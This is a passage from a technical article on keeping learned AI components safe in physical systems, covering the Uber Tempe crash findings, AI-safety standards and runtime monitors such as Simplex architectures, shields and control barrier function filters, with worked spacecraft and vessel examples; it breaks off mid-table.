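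The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

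After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

News coverage at the time conflated the decision to delay braking in Uber's own system with the decision to disable Volvo's. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the agency's preliminary findings that Uber's cars had no emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That concern explains the one-second delay in Uber's system. The final report gives two other reasons for disabling the Volvo system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake unit had no rule for which commands to follow if both systems sent them.

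These were real engineering problems, and any separate protection that shares the road, radio frequencies or brakes with the main system can have them. After the crash, Uber solved them by moving its radars to a different frequency and working out priorities with Volvo, and it left the factory system on during tests.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because Volvo was testing its own product and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it, and that finding did not depend on the exact simulation results.

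The operator in the driver's seat was the only remaining safeguard. The agency names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor safety management contributing. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, so if a danger had appeared at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking away. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a protection to fail in fewer than one case in ten. One trip by one driver can't establish a general failure rate for people, but a person with little to do for most of a drive is a poor substitute for an automatic brake.

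### The argument for keeping AI out of safety functions

Many engineers conclude that a safety function should contain no AI component at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety function has to work when the ordinary controls have already failed, often in conditions that nobody expected.
2. Engineers must be able to show beforehand that it will fail rarely enough, for example in no more than 1 of 1,000 demands.
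3. Nobody can show this for a learned component in such conditions.
4. A simpler device can do the job, and engineers can show how often it fails.

If all four premises hold, engineers should build the safety function from the simpler device. The first premise follows from the purpose of a safety function, and the second is what the integrity levels require. The third is mostly right today because a learned component has no complete specification to check it against, its training data may lack the rare cases that matter most, and testing alone would take an impractical number of trials. New methods could make this premise false, perhaps first for small networks with a narrow task.

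The fourth premise holds for the vessel, where a pressure switch is enough, but not for a pedestrian on a dark road, because no single reading passes a fixed limit when a person steps off the kerb. Volvo's emergency brake also had to recognise a pedestrian from radar and camera data. It was valuable in Tempe because it was separate from Uber's system, even though it was much more complicated than a pressure switch.

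The main counterargument is that learned detectors may catch dangers that fixed thresholds miss. If the liquid in the vessel starts to react and produce its own heat, the pressure may keep rising even after the trip cuts the heater at 8 bar. A learned detector that compares pressure, temperature and heating power might flag the problem at 6.5 bar. CISA and its partners allow for this, writing that software safety thresholds can shift from set-points to detecting increasingly sophisticated faults as operators' processes mature.

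The reply is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it appears to. Full heating raises the pressure by half a bar a minute, so engineers who know about the reaction can add a fixed rule that trips the vessel whenever the pressure rises faster than that. The learned detector is most useful for patterns that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, which are also the hardest to test it on.

Engineers can get much of the benefit and keep the simple trip by connecting the detector so that it can open the heater's switch but never hold it closed. If the detector misses a danger, the 8-bar trip still acts as before.

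Independent safety systems can also intervene when nothing is wrong. A detector that checks the vessel once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it stops the vessel unnecessarily about five times a year. If a real runaway reaction occurs once in 20 years, there are about 105 false shutdowns for each necessary one. Staff may then suppress the protection, as Uber did in response to false alarms. In processes that have no safe way to stop, a false shutdown can itself cause an accident.

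The arrangement also works only while nobody relies on the detector for safety. If the plant replaces its SIL 2 trip with a cheaper SIL 1 trip because it also has the detector, the detector becomes part of the safety function, and the plant has to show how often the detector fails.

### What standards and public agencies advise

The main international document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without changes. The report notes that established safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function.

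| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to cut the heat |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of wear in the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the trip's program |
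| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions by the resulting function | An AI tool writes the program for the trip's status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI component controls the heater, so its mistakes determine how often the trip must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An AI component plans maintenance from copied data |

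The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI. In Class II, additional methods can make up for what the standards lack, while no known methods can do so in Class III. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep learning models are expected to fall more often into Class II or III. The text also states that no adequate set of requirements is known for Class III at any level from A1 to C. At level D, ordinary methods of risk reduction are enough for every class.

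This is a stronger argument for separation than a plain ban on AI in the trip would be. On a strict reading, a Class III component that commands the heater directly is a problem even if the trip is fully independent, because the component affects how often the trip has to act. Engineers could try to move the component to level D by letting it write only set-points between 5 and 7 bar and leaving the heater to an ordinary controller. Level D is also the only level at which the report allows the AI to keep learning in operation.

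TR 5469 is informative, as the certification company Nemko points out, so a manufacturer cannot be in breach of it. A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in preparation. Part 1 is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of the earlier report and covers in general terms how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, but the text can still change at that stage.

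In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that it can mislead the people who rely on it by inventing plausible but false information.

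The guidance is less strict about AI that controls equipment without performing a safety function. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them and recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. A press release from the NSA, one of the co-authoring agencies, summarises the advice on human involvement as including people in critical decisions (NSA, 2025), which would leave room for automatic control of routine ones.

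On the vessel, a human in the loop could approve a new set-point every hour but could not approve every change in heating power. The agencies' guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties. A plant that lets a language model make safety decisions would be ignoring the agencies' advice, but the guidance itself does not prohibit this.

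## Monitors that hand control to a backup controller

Cutting the power makes the heated vessel safe because its pressure then falls by itself. A spacecraft drifting toward a space station at 0.5 m/s keeps drifting when its thrusters shut off. It needs a backup controller that can brake and a monitor that hands over control while there is still room to stop.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and was not designed for AI. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes it as a way to let factories replace control software without stopping production. The paper gives the example of a plant that never adopted a successful process improvement because the last change to its control code had halted the whole process.

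Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues therefore let redundant controllers produce different outputs, as long as they meet the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive.

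Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, while a verified component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

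Equipment needs a different check, because it may be impossible to determine whether a steering command is the right one. The monitor can still determine whether the backup controller could recover the equipment after the command. It rejects the command if recovery might not be possible, and otherwise lets it through. The AI component can therefore waste propellant or take a strange route, but it cannot put the equipment in a state from which the backup can't recover.

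The backup can be much less capable than the AI component. Zheng and colleagues stress that the two controllers need not have equivalent functions. On the approaching spacecraft, the backup only has to be able to stop the craft, not dock it.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one. The secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise. He also says engineers of any such system must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they assume can occur.

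### One decision cycle

Suppose the monitor on the spacecraft makes a decision every 10 seconds. A cycle then has four steps:

1. The sensors measure a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 0.5 m/s.
2. The AI component proposes coasting for the next 10 seconds.
3. The monitor calculates that this would bring the craft to 15 metres at the same speed. The backup needs 12.5 metres to stop, so that state is recoverable.
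4. The monitor accepts the command, and the craft coasts.

In the next cycle the AI component proposes coasting again. This would bring the craft to 10 metres, which is too close, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes at full strength. The craft comes to rest after 50 seconds, 2.5 metres from the station.

The switching rule is to accept a command a in state s only if:

f(s, a) ∈ R

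Here f(s, a) is the state at the next decision and R is the set of recoverable states. A monitor that checked only the current state would have allowed the craft to coast at 15 metres, because that state was still recoverable. By the next decision, it would have been too late to avoid the collision.

A coasting craft covers 5 metres per cycle, so the backup must take over whenever the distance at a decision is below:

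12.5 + 5 = 17.5 metres

This calculation assumes perfect sensors and brakes that act at once. Each departure from those assumptions increases the takeover distance.

| What the monitor allows for | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| Stopping from 0.5 m/s | 12.5 m |
| Also coasting for one 10-second cycle | 17.5 m |
| Also a true speed 0.02 m/s above the measured speed | 18.7 m |
| Also a true distance 0.5 m below the measured distance | 19.2 m |
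| Also a delay of 2 seconds before the brakes act | 20.3 m |

The speed error adds to the stopping distance in two ways, because a faster craft travels farther before it starts braking and then needs more room to stop. The switch to the backup can add a longer delay. In a three-computer version of Simplex, Sha and colleagues proved that the system replaces a faulty leading computer within two sampling periods after the fault becomes detectable. With 10-second periods, the spacecraft could coast 10 metres before the switch.

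The same allowance for the decision interval appears in a NASA study of drones. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, consider a drone that must move sideways to avoid another one flying toward it. The AI component may keep control while the distance between them is greater than:

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

D is the required separation, V the maximum speed of each drone, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. With a separation of 20 metres, a maximum speed of 10 m/s and an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 4 seconds to move aside. If the monitor checks once a second, the backup has to take over when the drones are 120 metres apart. With ten checks a second, 102 metres is enough.

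### Recoverable states computed in advance or during operation

A monitor can use a set of recoverable states that engineers computed beforehand, or it can simulate the backup at each decision. The spacecraft's rule v ≤ √(2ad) defines a precomputed set. For more complicated systems, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, mathematical functions that prove the backup will keep the system inside a given region. The monitor then only has to evaluate a formula, which is fast and easy to check.

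Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can derive a backup controller and a switching rule directly when the system's equations and limits are linear, but that no direct approach exists when they are nonlinear.

A precomputed rule can also be too cautious. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a simple method that shrinks the recoverable region by the largest change any command could cause in one time step. Suppose the spacecraft can accelerate as strongly as it brakes. After 10 seconds of full acceleration from 0.5 m/s, it has covered 5.5 metres and is moving at 0.6 m/s, so it needs another 18 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes the worst command would therefore take over below 23.5 metres, even if the AI component proposed only to coast.

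A monitor that simulates the proposed command can allow coasting down to 17.5 metres. It can also use current information about the craft, such as its mass. If the craft has burned enough propellant to lose a fifth of its mass, the same thrusters slow it by 0.0125 m/s every second, and the stopping distance falls from 12.5 metres to 10. A fixed rule based on a full tank would not account for this shorter distance.

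But the simulation has to finish before the next decision, and its model has to be accurate. If the sensors or the model have errors, the monitor has to calculate every state the craft could reach given those errors, not just simulate one path. It can accept the command only if all of those states are safe.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the original architecture, engineers have to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by having the monitor check a complete escape plan before each command. Both the AI component and the backup can then be unverified "black boxes".

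Suppose the spacecraft is 22 metres from the station, and the AI component proposes coasting for 10 seconds. The backup controller extends this into a full plan to coast for 10 seconds, brake for 50, and then stay still. The monitor simulates the plan and finds that the craft would stop 4.5 metres from the station. It stores the plan and carries out the first step.

At 17 metres, the AI component again proposes coasting. A plan that starts with coasting would now need 17.5 metres, so the monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next step is to brake. The monitor also continues with the stored plan if the backup crashes or proposes a plan that would hit the station, because the stored plan has already passed the check.

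Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits whatever the two controllers output, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans. The first stored plan is safe, and the monitor replaces a stored plan only with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. A safe plan must keep the system within its limits forever, so it has to end in a condition that can last, such as standing still.

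A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The AI component keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

They tested the design in simulation, first on robots crossing a circle to reach the opposite side. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposed plans, and all the robots still reached their targets. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum of 1.7. In another run, with seven robots, the backup controller itself produced an unsafe plan, and the stored plan kept the robots apart.

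The other test used simulated F-16 aircraft flying toward the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which the researchers had adapted to handle groups of aircraft rather than just pairs. The monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the original avoidance system | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
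|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case shows a benefit beyond safety. The original system also prevented a collision, but it forced the aircraft onto much wider detours than the separation limit required.

These are strong results for a backup that was shown to be unsafe, but the guarantee depends on the aircraft model being correct. Computing time is also a concern. The laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, while the system makes a decision every two seconds. If a check takes too long, the monitor follows the stored plan, so the aircraft stay safe but the AI component no longer controls them.

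The robot simulations were much faster to check. With seven robots, calculating every position they could reach took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances.

### Neural Simplex

In early versions of Simplex, the AI component stayed off after a takeover until a person turned it back on. Neural Simplex can return control to its neural network automatically, and it retrains the network while the backup controller is running. During that time, the network's commands go only to a simulation, and the training penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

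Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s and can stop within 20 centimetres. At full speed, the backup takes over if a command would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle: 20 for braking, 20 as a safety distance and 1 for gaps between the sensors. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

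The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Ordinary training helped less, even with 3 million additional samples. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller when they are arranged differently.

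Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. No command can undo an excessive dose, so the backup's only action is to turn off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after 61 updates.

In a further experiment with a pendulum, the researchers replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting network proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 tests. When they instead trained on the original command with a penalty, the network proposed none. If a system records only the corrected commands, the AI component's training data omits its mistakes.

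The monitor is still needed after retraining. The retrained rover network still proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, and every update produces a new network that nobody has verified.

### A small satellite and recent work on backups

Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*, applied the Simplex approach to a satellite built from six standard 10-centimetre units. A monitor switches from an unverified attitude controller to a verified one if the unverified controller leaves its permitted range of behaviour or has to operate outside the conditions set for it. The researchers formally specified safety properties and proved that the outputs of the verified controller, the monitor and the combined system never violate them.

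The properties in this proof describe the actuators' limits. For example, if an actuator can safely produce only a certain torque, the system will never command more, regardless of what the unverified controller outputs. But a command can stay within the torque limit and still turn a sensor toward the Sun. Guaranteeing that this won't happen would require proving a separate property about the satellite's attitude.

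Newer work addresses the design of the backup itself. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) presents a method for automatically computing backups that keep the system within its limits and return it to its normal operating region by a deadline. The method searches for the largest region in which each backup can do this.

They convert the deadline into a minimum rate of recovery. If r is the smallest distance from the target state to the edge of the normal region, S the largest distance to the edge of the safe region and k the number of control steps allowed, then a measure of the system's deviation has to shrink at each step by at least the fraction:

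1 − (r/S)^(2/k)

If r is half of S, the measure has to shrink by about 13 percent per step when the backup has ten steps, and by 24 percent when it has five. A shorter deadline therefore requires a more aggressive backup, which may work from very few starting states. In simulations of an inverted pendulum, Adhikary and Dey found usable backups for deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but those for a 1-second deadline were unusable because their regions were too small. The method also relies on linear approximations, so its guarantees weaken when the real system behaves differently.

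In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to hold it, which saves communication and computing time. The monitor predicts the next state from both choices. If that state breaks a limit, the monitor switches to a precomputed backup command and the shortest interval. On the spacecraft, the monitor would check "coast for 20 seconds" separately from "coast for 10 seconds", because the longer coast raises the takeover distance from 17.5 to 22.5 metres.

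On three simulated systems, the learned controllers waited on average 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between commands as a conventional method did. The researchers also trained a version with a penalty for breaking the limit but no monitor to enforce it, and its violation rate reached 35 percent.

In another test, which simulated a quadrotor in three dimensions, the learned controller never triggered the monitor. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the backup did not hold at the shortest interval they used in this test. The lack of interventions is good evidence about the learned controller in those tests, but it is no evidence of whether the backup would have saved the quadrotor.

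### Weak points and remedies

A backup may be valid only in a small region. Suppose the spacecraft's backup can hold it still only if it is already moving at less than 0.05 m/s. The monitor would then have to keep the spacecraft below that speed while the AI component is in control, and the last 50 metres would take almost 17 minutes. Mehmood and colleagues suggest having the backup first steer the system into the region where a simple controller provably works. The spacecraft's backup would brake first and then hold it still, and the monitor would have to check both stages.

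Several backups together can also cover more states than a single backup can. In Adhikary and Dey's pendulum simulation, the backup with the faster recovery could not take over at first because the pendulum was outside the region it covered. Another backup moved the pendulum closer to its target, and then the faster one took over.

Damage can also shrink the region. If half of the spacecraft's braking thrusters fail, its stopping distance doubles to 25 metres, so a 17.5-metre takeover distance is no longer enough. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that the original Simplex design may not work after a physical failure changes how the system moves, and they propose a version that handles software and physical failures together. A simpler precaution is to calculate the takeover distance for the weakest braking that engineers expect, although the backup controller then takes over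 earlier.

Control can also pass back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the backup takes over at 15 metres and returns control as soon as one more cycle of coasting would be safe. It brakes for 30 seconds, which brings the craft to 4.5 metres at 0.2 m/s, and then returns control. The AI component coasts for one cycle, and the backup has to take over again. Frequent switching can waste propellant, and in some systems it can cause instability even if each controller is stable by itself.

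The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, as the rover does with its distances of 81 and 41 centimetres. Neural Simplex can also simulate the AI component for several steps and return control only if it would not trigger another takeover. Adhikary and Dey require each controller to stay in charge for at least two control steps. These rules reduce rapid switching, but an AI component that keeps making the same mistake will still lose control to the backup again. It needs retraining, or it should stay off until a person has examined the problem.

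Sharing a sensor with the AI component is as dangerous for the monitor as it is for the vessel's trip. Suppose the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high. When it shows 17.5 metres, the craft is actually 12.5 metres from the station, but the monitor allows another 10 seconds of coasting. The backup controller then starts braking at a true distance of 7.5 metres, and the craft hits the station at about 0.32 m/s, even though every calculation was correct for the distance the sensor reported.

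A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the error. It is better to give the monitor a separate sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar if the AI component uses a camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the more general point that copies of the same system remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces such faults. If the two distance readings disagree, the monitor can use the shorter one, although a sensor that reads too low will then cause unnecessary takeovers.

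Such false interventions tempt operators to disable the monitor. With all the allowances in the table, the spacecraft's backup always takes over at 19 metres. When the sensors are exact and the brakes act at once, the craft could safely coast to 17.5 metres. If its work regularly takes it to 19 metres, the monitor will interrupt it repeatedly.

Engineers can often reduce false interventions without giving up the safety margin. If the monitor decides every second instead of every 10 seconds, the takeover distance falls from 20.3 to 15.6 metres with the same allowances for errors and delay. Checking the actual command, instead of assuming the worst possible one, also avoids unnecessary takeovers, and a backup that finds better escape plans lets the monitor accept more commands. Retraining the AI system reduces the need for justified interventions. Operators also have less reason to switch off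 a monitor that interrupts 8 runs in 1,000 than one that interrupts 100.

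## Filters that correct a single command

A safety filter passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. The AI component stays in control and proposes the next command. This is a lighter intervention than the monitor's. When the spacecraft approaching the station gets too close to coast for another cycle, the monitor discards the AI component's command and the backup controller brakes at full strength.

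Suppose the AI component commands full acceleration toward the station and a little thrust to the left. A switch discards both parts, whereas a filter limits the acceleration and lets the sideways thrust through. Many papers call both devices filters because both sit between the AI component and the actuators, but here the word means only a device that corrects the command.

### Shielding

Some AI components choose from a short list of commands, such as opening or closing a valve. For these components, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for computing in advance which commands are safe in each state, from a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of how the system responds. The result, called a shield, works like a table of permitted commands.

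Two of their example rules are that a water tank must never fall below 1 litre and that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Suppose both rules apply to one tank, and the AI component sets its outlet valve once a second. The open valve drains 1 litre a second. A supply pipe sometimes adds a litre a second and sometimes adds nothing. The rules are:

G (level ≥ 1)

G ((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

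X means "one second from now", XX two seconds and XXX three. The second formula means that if the valve is closed now and open a second later, it also stays open for the two seconds after that. Together, the rules give this table:

| Valve | Water level | Permitted settings for the next second |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 litres or more | Open or closed |
| Closed | 1 to 3 litres | Closed |
| Open for 1 or 2 seconds so far | Any level the shield lets the tank reach | Open |
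| Open for 3 seconds or more | 2 litres or more | Open or closed |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 litre | Closed |

If the AI component opened the valve at 3 litres, it would break no rule for the first two seconds. But if the supply added nothing, the tank would run empty in the third second, and closing the valve early to prevent this would break the other rule. The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve at 3 litres.

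A computer finds such cases by treating the problem as a game in which one player sets the valve and the other controls the supply as unhelpfully as possible. It first deletes every state that breaks a rule. Then it deletes every state in which every valve setting could lead to a deleted state, and it repeats this step until no more states can be deleted. The shield permits a command only if it cannot lead to a deleted state.

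The shield can either give the AI component a list of safe commands to choose from, or check the component's choice and correct it if it is unsafe. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the second arrangement, in which the shield might replace a robot's unsafe move with a right turn. In both cases, the guarantee holds however badly the AI component has learned, because the shield depends only on the rule and the model.

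The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real system might do. If the open valve actually drained 1.5 litres a second, the shield would still allow it to be opened with 4 litres in the tank, and the tank would run dry in the third second.

Tables also become too large when a system has many quantities that must be measured finely. A spacecraft's position and velocity in three dimensions take six numbers, and dividing each into 100 steps gives 10¹² states. A coarser model makes the table smaller, but for thrust and torque, engineers usually replace the table with a formula.

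### Control barrier functions

The formula starts from a quantity h that is at or above zero on the safe side of a limit. For the approaching spacecraft:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the station and v²/(2a) the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The filter then requires:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. With γ = 0.05 per second, h may shrink at a rate of at most 5 percent of its current value per second. The craft may use up room quickly when it has a lot, but this limit tightens as the room shrinks, and at h = 0 it may not lose any more. If some available command can always satisfy this condition, h is a control barrier function.

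The γ term makes the filter act before h reaches 0. In theory, applying the rule only at h = 0 would be enough, but a computer that checks the craft at intervals would almost never catch it at exactly that value.

At a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 0.5 m/s, with braking of 0.01 m/s², h is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 metres. It may therefore shrink by 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.375 metres per second. Coasting would shrink it by 0.5, because the distance falls while the stopping distance stays the same. If u is the acceleration toward the station, the condition becomes:

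dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −0.5 − 50u ≥ −0.375

u ≤ −0.0025 m/s²

The filter turns the proposed coasting into braking at a quarter of full strength. If the AI component had proposed braking at 0.004 m/s², the command would have passed unchanged. The switch, which decides every 10 seconds, would still let the craft coast.

The table shows how the two designs respond if the craft is moving at 0.5 m/s and the AI component proposes to coast.

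| Distance | h | Command after the filter | Command after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | Coast | Coast |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | Coast | Coast |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | Brake at 0.0025 m/s² | Coast |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | Brake at 0.005 m/s² | Coast |
| 15 m | 2.5 m | Brake at 0.0075 m/s² | Brake at 0.01 m/s² |

The filter starts braking at 20 metres, 5 metres earlier than the switch. This is strictly a false intervention, because the craft could have safely coasted for another 10 seconds. Engineers can reduce such interventions by raising γ. At 0.1 per second, the filter would let the craft coast to 17.5 metres but would then have to brake harder. At 0.02 per second, it would start braking gently at 37.5 metres.

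With several thrusters and several limits, the filter solves an optimisation problem at each update:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dhᵢ/dt ≥ −γᵢhᵢ for every limit i

u_AI is the command the AI component proposed, and u is the command sent to the actuators. The first expression measures the difference between them, so the solution is the permitted command nearest to u_AI. This design is called an active set invariance filter. If the command affects the system's motion linearly, as thrust does here, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

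### Four designs for spacecraft docking

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, compared filters with switches on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft. The spacecraft started 9.85 kilometres from its target and could produce 1 newton of thrust along each axis. The conventional controller steering it ignored the safety limits.

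The first limit allowed a speed of 0.2 m/s at the target and about 0.004 m/s more for each metre away from it, or 0.6 m/s at 100 metres and 4.3 m/s at 1 kilometre. The second capped the speed along each axis at 10 m/s.

The study tested a switch and a filter, each in an explicit and an implicit version. The explicit versions use a precomputed safe set, and the implicit ones simulate the backup controller at each update.

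| Design | Behaviour in the simulation | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | Held the craft on the edge of the safe set | 1.00 |
| Explicit filter | Intervened earlier and never touched the edge | 3.25 |
| Implicit switch | Kept switching rapidly between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit filter | Looked the same as the explicit filter | 13.33 |

The times are averages over 100 simulations. Simulating the backup takes most of the computing time in the implicit designs, even though they simulate only 5 seconds ahead. Using a filter instead of a switch added much less time and removed the rapid switching. Dunlap and colleagues recommend the explicit designs for their speed, but these require someone to write down the safe set, which is fairly easy for two speed limits.

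### Tests with drones

A simulated spacecraft moves exactly as its equations predict, so Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. They flew small drones in a cage along scaled-down spacecraft trajectories. A neural network steered the simulated craft around another spacecraft to inspect 99 points on it.

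The filter enforced six barrier functions at once. One kept enough room to brake before a collision, one kept the craft within 1,000 metres of its target, and one lowered the speed limit as the craft got closer. The other three limited the speed along each axis to 1 m/s. At 20 metres from the target's centre, the collision limit alone would have allowed an approach at about 1.25 m/s, but the speed limit near the target allowed only 0.24 m/s, which left a large margin in case something went wrong.

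In one test, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that steered straight at the target. The filter kept the simulated craft at the collision distance of 10 metres. The real drone followed that trajectory with small errors and crossed the boundary. The filter received only the simulated position, so it did not correct those errors.

When the filter used the drone's measured position instead, both the drone and the simulated craft crossed the boundary, then settled around it rather than continuing to the target. The barrier condition explains this, because −γh becomes positive when h falls below zero, and the filter then allows only commands that raise h. This is useful, but it doesn't undo a collision, so a real system would need a buffer larger than the expected error. At the scale used, a drone 1.5 centimetres off course corresponded to a spacecraft one metre off course.

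The filter also reduced performance. The network had trained without the safety limits, and the filter often slowed the craft. The craft flew a slightly tighter orbit and missed some of the inspection points, although it saved fuel because its thrusters changed its speed by 10 m/s less in total. The researchers count the test as a success because the network stayed within the limits and mostly on task. An operator who needed every point inspected would have to retrain the network or relax a limit.

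A second filter, based on how the drones themselves fly, protected the laboratory. It had to intervene when measurement noise pushed the network's trajectory toward a wall. The inspection filter could not have prevented this because none of its six functions described the wall.

### Timing on space processors

A filter has to finish its calculation before the next command is due, and processors built to withstand radiation are often slower than ordinary ones. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed filters for the same inspection task on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor. They estimate that the task requires at most ten updates a second, or one every 100 milliseconds.

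They also tested a discrete version of the filter, intended for slow updates. The ordinary condition is checked only at the moment of each update, but the command stays in force until the next one. If the approaching craft brakes at 0.0025 m/s² for 10 seconds, h falls from 7.5 metres to 3.84. Applying the condition continuously would have kept h at 4.55 metres or more. The discrete filter avoids this problem by predicting the state at the next update. But the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the command appears squared in the discrete condition, and the filter needs a slower, more general solver.

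These results are from the radiation-tolerant processor, for starting states inside the safe set. The typical time is the average of the middle half of 10,000 measurements.

| Filter | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.40 ms |
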